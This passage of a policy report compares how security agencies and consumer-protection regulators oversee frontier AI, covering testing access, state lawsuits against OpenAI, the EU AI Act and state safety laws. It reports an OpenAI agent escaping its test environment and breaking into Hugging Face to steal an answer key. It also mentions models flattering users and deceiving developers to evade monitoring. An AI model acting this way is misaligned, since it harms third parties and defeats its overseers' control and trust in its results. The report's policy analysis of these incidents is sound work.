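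The essay matters because officials read *Qiushi* for signs of what the leadership thinks, but it does not bind any company. It also supports China's case for a larger role in international AI governance, so some of its audience was probably abroad. A rule requiring developers to test whether their models resist shutdown or copy themselves would be better evidence of a policy change. That month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, which could lead to such a rule.

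### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI developed or used solely for national defence or national security. The government specifies which AI qualifies by presidential decree. This gives ministers more control over the boundary than the EU's wording does, and may make the boundary clearer, since officials can name particular uses. A model sold to both the army and banks would still fall under the Act for its civilian uses.

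The science ministry enforces the Act. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks, and the ministry can investigate and order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The country also has an AI Safety Institute, which is part of a state-funded electronics laboratory and has no power to ban a model.

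Japan's AI promotion law of 2025 describes AI as important to national security but contains no general exemption for defence. An exemption is less necessary there because the law imposes no fines and mainly allows the government to investigate problems, give advice and ask companies to cooperate. It matters much more in the EU, where inspectors could otherwise demand documents from an intelligence service's supplier. Japan's defence ministry issued its own guidelines for AI in military equipment in June 2025.

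### What allies share

Governments can share testing methods more easily than test results, and results more easily than the models themselves. Britain's institute shares testing methods by publishing Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. If two institutes run the same test in the same software, they can compare scores without arguing over whether one gave the model more time or better tools.

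The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and later that year they jointly examined versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. In November, they formed an international network with institutes from several other governments to work on common methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain with similar organisations.

Governments usually share secret results more narrowly. An intelligence service normally shows a partner a report on the condition that the partner does not pass it on without the service's permission. If the NSA told GCHQ that a model could find flaws in a certain kind of network, GCHQ might be unable to tell the AI Security Institute, let alone a French or Japanese tester. The institute's closeness to GCHQ probably helps, because some of its staff can hold clearances and ask the right people. No government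 has published how often such results reach a civilian tester.

A foreign government can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and since 2026 access has also depended on the US government. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

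An administration official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". But leading developers had previously let the institute test models before release. The policy must have been newer than the official implied, or officials had not applied it consistently.

A short delay might be justified if a model had found serious flaws in American networks. But the British testers were unlikely to attack those networks, and they might have found safeguard weaknesses that the American agencies had missed. British systems also needed protecting. In the earlier example, a covered model went through a 30-day American review followed by a six-week stage for trusted partners. A British tester who had to wait for the review to end would have 42 days before public release instead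 of 72. If the developer skipped the partners' stage, the tester might have no time before release.

The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report, says that American developers can again give Britain early access without defying the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but it was probably longer because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the Politico report.

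American developers therefore seem free to give Britain early access for now, but it is unclear whether the secret framework guarantees this. Conner still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as an open question on 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report. The reported reversal concerned Britain, so little can be inferred from it about France, Japan or the EU. The government also helps choose a covered model's trusted partners under Executive Order 14409, so officials would have a say if a developer wanted to include a foreign institute.

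Officials can stop such sharing without the framework. The June order against Anthropic cut off the British institute along with other foreign users, and a private request in September had much the same effect. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access from open politics to national security. A written agreement between the two governments could set a maximum delay and require the Americans to give reasons for it. British testers would then have more certainty than they had when they learned of a reversal from a newspaper, though an American president could still withdraw.

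## How do their priorities differ from those of consumer-protection regulators?

When American officials delayed Britain's tests of new models in September, they said they wanted to secure American systems first. A consumer-protection regulator would instead ask questions such as whether the developer had told its customers the truth and whether the product could hurt them. These regulators mostly act in public, after a product is on sale, and American ones usually need a court's support to force a company to change. The two kinds of authority now overlap more because several American states began in 2026 to use consumer law against AI that hacks computers or escapes control.

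### American regulators and their cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no general AI statute to enforce, so it relies mainly on a law that bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

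The FTC used the ban on deception against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC used the ban on unfairness against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. In December 2023 Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

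The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the power the agency had most often used to win refunds. The FTC can demand information more easily. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI, Meta and five other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

State attorneys general were more aggressive towards AI developers in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June under its consumer law. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* supports the suit's premise that state consumer laws do not exempt AI.

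The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers although it could encourage self-harm and violence, and of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Its ten counts range from unfair practices to negligence and public nuisance, and it seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

OpenAI could owe up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13. If the court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million, about 0.02 per cent of the $850 billion valuation of OpenAI given in the complaint. An order to redesign the product would probably matter more to the company.

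Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their complaints share lawyers and long passages, but Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states filed separately, so nine state courts now have similar claims. The states say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also object to models that flatter users and imitate emotion, which they see as a way to make people dependent. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

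Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. The states' examples may all predate the version for teenagers that the company introduced in August, but the states doubt that the current product is any safer. They can build on a recent success against Meta, which agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement, with stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, to end claims from nearly every state.

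### The European Union's categories

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent many of the same harms. It mainly sorts systems by use, as Biden's 2024 framework did for American security agencies. Its duties apply to companies as well as public bodies.

| Category | Examples | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, exploiting children's vulnerabilities | Nobody may sell or use them | 2 February 2025 |
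| Prohibited, added in 2026 | "Nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Tools for hiring, credit scoring or school admissions | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk products | AI that controls safety in a lift | Much the same | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
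| Limited-risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Mostly 2 August 2026 |

Almost no duties apply to most other systems, such as spam filters. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, set the revised dates. Because of the delay, an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool today has to rely on older anti-discrimination laws and on data protection law. Once the high-risk rules apply, people will also be able to ask for an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them.

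### How the two approaches compare

| | National security agencies | Consumer-protection regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Harm they fear | Cyberattacks, weapons, a rival's gain | Deception, injury, loss of money or privacy |
| Whom they protect | The state, its forces and critical services | Users, especially children |
| Evidence | Secret tests and intelligence about what a model could do | Company documents, experts and cases of harm |
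| Timing | Preferably before release | Usually after release in the US, often before sale in the EU |
| What is public | Often only the decision, and sometimes not even that | Most complaints, rulings and settlements |
| Remedy | Delay, restricted access, loss of a licence or contract | Fines, refunds, court-ordered changes |
| Appeal | No procedure for informal requests, narrow review of export orders | The ordinary courts |

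Most of these differences follow from when each regulator acts. An agency that acts before release has no injuries to examine, so it has to judge a model by what it could do. A regulator that waits for injuries has firmer evidence, but only because people have already been hurt.

The burden of proof differs too. Florida has to prove its claims against OpenAI, and the company can see the evidence, answer it and appeal. A developer that receives an informal request from officials has none of these protections. But court cases take longer than informal requests. Florida and OpenAI spent part of the summer disputing which court should hear the case, until a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). The restriction on GPT-5.6 had begun and ended by then.

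Consumer regulators and security agencies also weigh harm differently. A consumer regulator can open a case over one child's death, while a security agency has little reason to act on a single death unless it reveals a threat to many others. The theft of a model's weights, however, may alarm a security agency before any customer has noticed a problem.

### Two governments look at OpenAI

The federal government and the states both acted against OpenAI in June 2026, for almost unrelated reasons. Florida filed a complaint about the models Floridians were already using. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at federal officials' request.

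The federal officials published no findings. They were presumably worried about how well GPT-5.6 could break into computers, since the executive order on frontier models covers cyber abilities. OpenAI agreed to wait, although the officials had no known legal power to make it do so. Nothing public suggests that they examined how the model would talk to a depressed teenager or handle a child's data, and the order doesn't require them to. When they cleared the model in July, parents could not tell from the decision whether it was suitable for a 14-year-old.

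Florida looked at advertisements, conversations, injuries and data collection. Its lawyers can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath, which the executive order does not allow the NSA to do. But a state court has no team that can measure how well a model can hack, and the states have no right to see a classified test. If OpenAI cited the federal clearance in its defence, the states might be unable to check the evidence for it.

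Neither national security agencies nor consumer-protection regulators prevented an OpenAI agent from breaking into Hugging Face. In July OpenAI tested the hacking skills of the agent, which was powered by GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with the usual filters against dangerous cyber activity turned off. The agent escaped the test environment and got into the company's systems to steal the answer key, carrying out more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models only after Hugging Face had detected it and told the FBI.

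The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general set out these facts in a letter to Altman on 3 August. They said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and told it to keep all relevant records and protect whistleblowers. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed the letter. Iowa's suit has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

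Florida went further on 28 September, asking the court for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion cites the Hugging Face attack and tens of thousands of other incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating. Most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real harm. OpenAI responded that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

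If the court grants the order, a consumer-protection official will be restricting models before release, and more broadly than the federal government did in June. The White House asked OpenAI to limit one finished model, while Florida wants to control how the company develops all its future models.

### Where the aims conflict

The priorities of state attorneys general and security agencies conflict over testing. In their August letter, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. Security agencies depend on such tests. A developer that stopped them would know less about which models might cross the NSA's threshold, and it would have less to tell the government when it asked for an early assessment. The states' demand was still reasonable as a temporary measure, because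 OpenAI had failed to contain the last test. In the long term, standards for isolating such tests would serve both sides better.

A consumer regulator generally wants a company to warn people of a danger (one of Florida's counts is failure to warn), while a security agency may want the same company to stay silent. The right choice depends on who can use the information. Attackers can exploit an unpatched software flaw, so it makes sense to keep the flaw secret for a short time. If a chatbot tends to encourage self-harm, parents can act on a warning immediately and an attacker gains almost nothing from it. An agency that keeps every test result secret treats both cases alike.

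Authorities can disagree about whether a model's **safeguards** protect people or make it less useful. The states want OpenAI's models to refuse more requests. The Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk partly because Claude's restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks. A developer can offer separate versions, with strong safeguards for the public and fewer for the armed forces, but it then has to keep the less restricted one secure. A model without its usual filters carried out the Hugging Face attack after its developer failed to contain it.

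**Privacy** is probably the hardest conflict to settle, because data that a consumer regulator tries to keep off the market may be useful to an intelligence service. In December 2024 the FTC acted against the data broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel for selling records of people's movements, including visits to clinics and places of worship. Its order banned them from selling or using such sensitive location data, with limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so it protected people more fully from advertisers than from the government.

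Hickok similarly criticizes the June executive order because it calls for prosecutors to pursue AI-enabled hacking but does not mention the mass collection of personal information to train models, or what those models can infer about people. The NSA gets early access to models trained on that information.

### Where they agree

National security agencies and consumer-protection regulators both want developers to protect their models from theft, because a stolen model without its safeguards endangers customers as well as governments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine American and international frameworks for frontier AI, including six state bills, and finds security measures in all but the one that Anthropic proposed. Consumer regulators already had experience with security, since the FTC has long treated careless data security as an unfair practice.

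They also agree that companies should report serious incidents. Security agencies want to know about attacks so they can warn other targets, and consumer regulators want to know whether a company's safety claims are true. MLex (2026) quotes Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend as saying that regulators should ideally get such information before a serious incident.

Regulators who agree on the principle of incident reporting still face practical problems. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so a developer that hasn't noticed its agent attacking someone doesn't yet have to report it. A reporting rule would have helped little in the first days of the Hugging Face attack unless it had also required OpenAI to monitor its tests. Confidentiality is another problem, because a company may tell a security agency more if it knows the report will stay secret,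 but a consumer regulator may want to use that report in court.

### State frontier-safety laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines the security agencies' concerns with the consumer regulators' methods. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models' weights. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

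New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with the Great American AI Act, a draft federal law from June 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | Same as California |
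| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Required | Required every six months |

The states' definition of catastrophe leaves out most of the harms that worry consumer regulators. CSIS puts the usual threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides in a year, those deaths would probably not count as a catastrophe under these laws. The EU's rules for general-purpose models cover a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

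SB 53 may not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. According to MLex, the law's requirement to notify the state does not clearly apply to incidents that are neither deadly nor seriously damaging. Regulators could have learned a lot from a near miss like this one. The federal draft improves on SB 53 because an incident could count even if no one was hurt. But unlike the state laws, it leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

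For three years, the federal draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, clearly including SB 53. Laws of general application would survive, so state attorneys general could still sue under ordinary consumer law. States would therefore lose the laws they wrote for catastrophic risk and keep older ones written for false advertising and unsafe goods, though the draft would let them enforce the new federal rules.

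### Does a security lens crowd out everyday harms?

The claim is fairly accurate for government testing. Britain's institute does not focus on bias, and the American benchmark for covered models measures only hacking ability. No comparable federal programme tests new models for bad medical advice or for how they treat children. A developer with limited staff will presumably prepare for the security test, because it can delay the product.

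Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists 27 bills on civil liberties and consumer protection, which the law firm selected in August. Only one had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove sexually exploitative images within 48 hours of a victim's notice. Security measures have an easier route because members of Congress can attach them to the defence bill, which must pass every year, as they did with this year's chip controls. Bills on chatbots for children have no equivalent annual bill, though the House did pass a package in June that would require chatbots to tell minors that they are not human.

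Dislike of regulation explains other setbacks better than concern about security does. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its own order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, and cited the administration's policy against burdening AI innovation. The EU postponed its high-risk rules largely because technical standards were late and companies wanted more time. CSIS describes a presidential order, also from December 2025, that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such challenges threaten SB 53, which focuses on catastrophic risk, as much as they threaten a law on chatbots.

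The states are the best evidence against the claim that worry about rogue AI distracts from everyday harms. All 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August were Republicans, although the Republican president prefers voluntary agreements. A security incident prompted many of them to get involved, but the suits that followed in October dealt mainly with deception and harm to children. Worry about rogue AI seems to have increased their interest in everyday harms, though it may still distract them. Idaho's complaint warns of "civilizational collapse" alongside dead relatives and cyberattacks, and a court could spend years on that argument while a simpler case about teenagers waits.

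### Can consumer law handle rare catastrophes?

Consumer law is not limited to small harms. The FTC can act when an injury is only likely, and a court can forbid conduct before it hurts more people. Florida argues in its complaint that ChatGPT's design is defective partly because OpenAI knew its technology might cause human extinction, though it then turns to dangers it calls more immediate.

On 12 November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies cannot reliably control their models and have admitted that the results could be catastrophic. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes very badly. The groups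 want to freeze the companies' models, according to Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026).

Unlike a state, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and a catastrophe that has not happened has not caused them such a loss. They may be able to rely on what they have spent responding to the danger. The companies' warnings are useful evidence that the risk is serious, but a judge cannot tell from a chief executive's guess about the whole future of AI which model is dangerous or what would make it safe.

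Lawyers also disagree about whether consumer law covers internal tests. Alan Raul, who heads the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that it was a "stretch" to apply consumer law to a non-commercial test that did not directly affect consumers. Hugging Face's policy manager said the agent had read no user records. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which represents the non-profits in the November suit, suggested a narrower case in which a state could compare what OpenAI told the public about its safety practices with what it did.

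Dong's approach avoids most of the difficulty because a state would only have to show that customers relied on, or could have been misled by, a promise the company did not keep, rather than prove that a catastrophe was likely. Judges routinely decide such cases. State frontier-safety laws would help, since a published safety framework gives investigators a written promise to check. However, a cautious company may respond by promising less.

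Fines and damages are much less useful against a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose an accident would cause $5 trillion in harm to others and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but a company worth $850 billion has an expected loss of $850 million, about 17 per cent of that. Insurance would not close the gap. The non-profits' complaint cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

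Consumer law can therefore be applied to catastrophic risk, but it gives companies too little incentive to prevent that risk and judges few technical means to measure it. A state could use consumer law to stop a company from lying about its safety tests, but not to find out whether a new model can design a pathogen, because that takes specialists, a secure laboratory and access to the model before its release.
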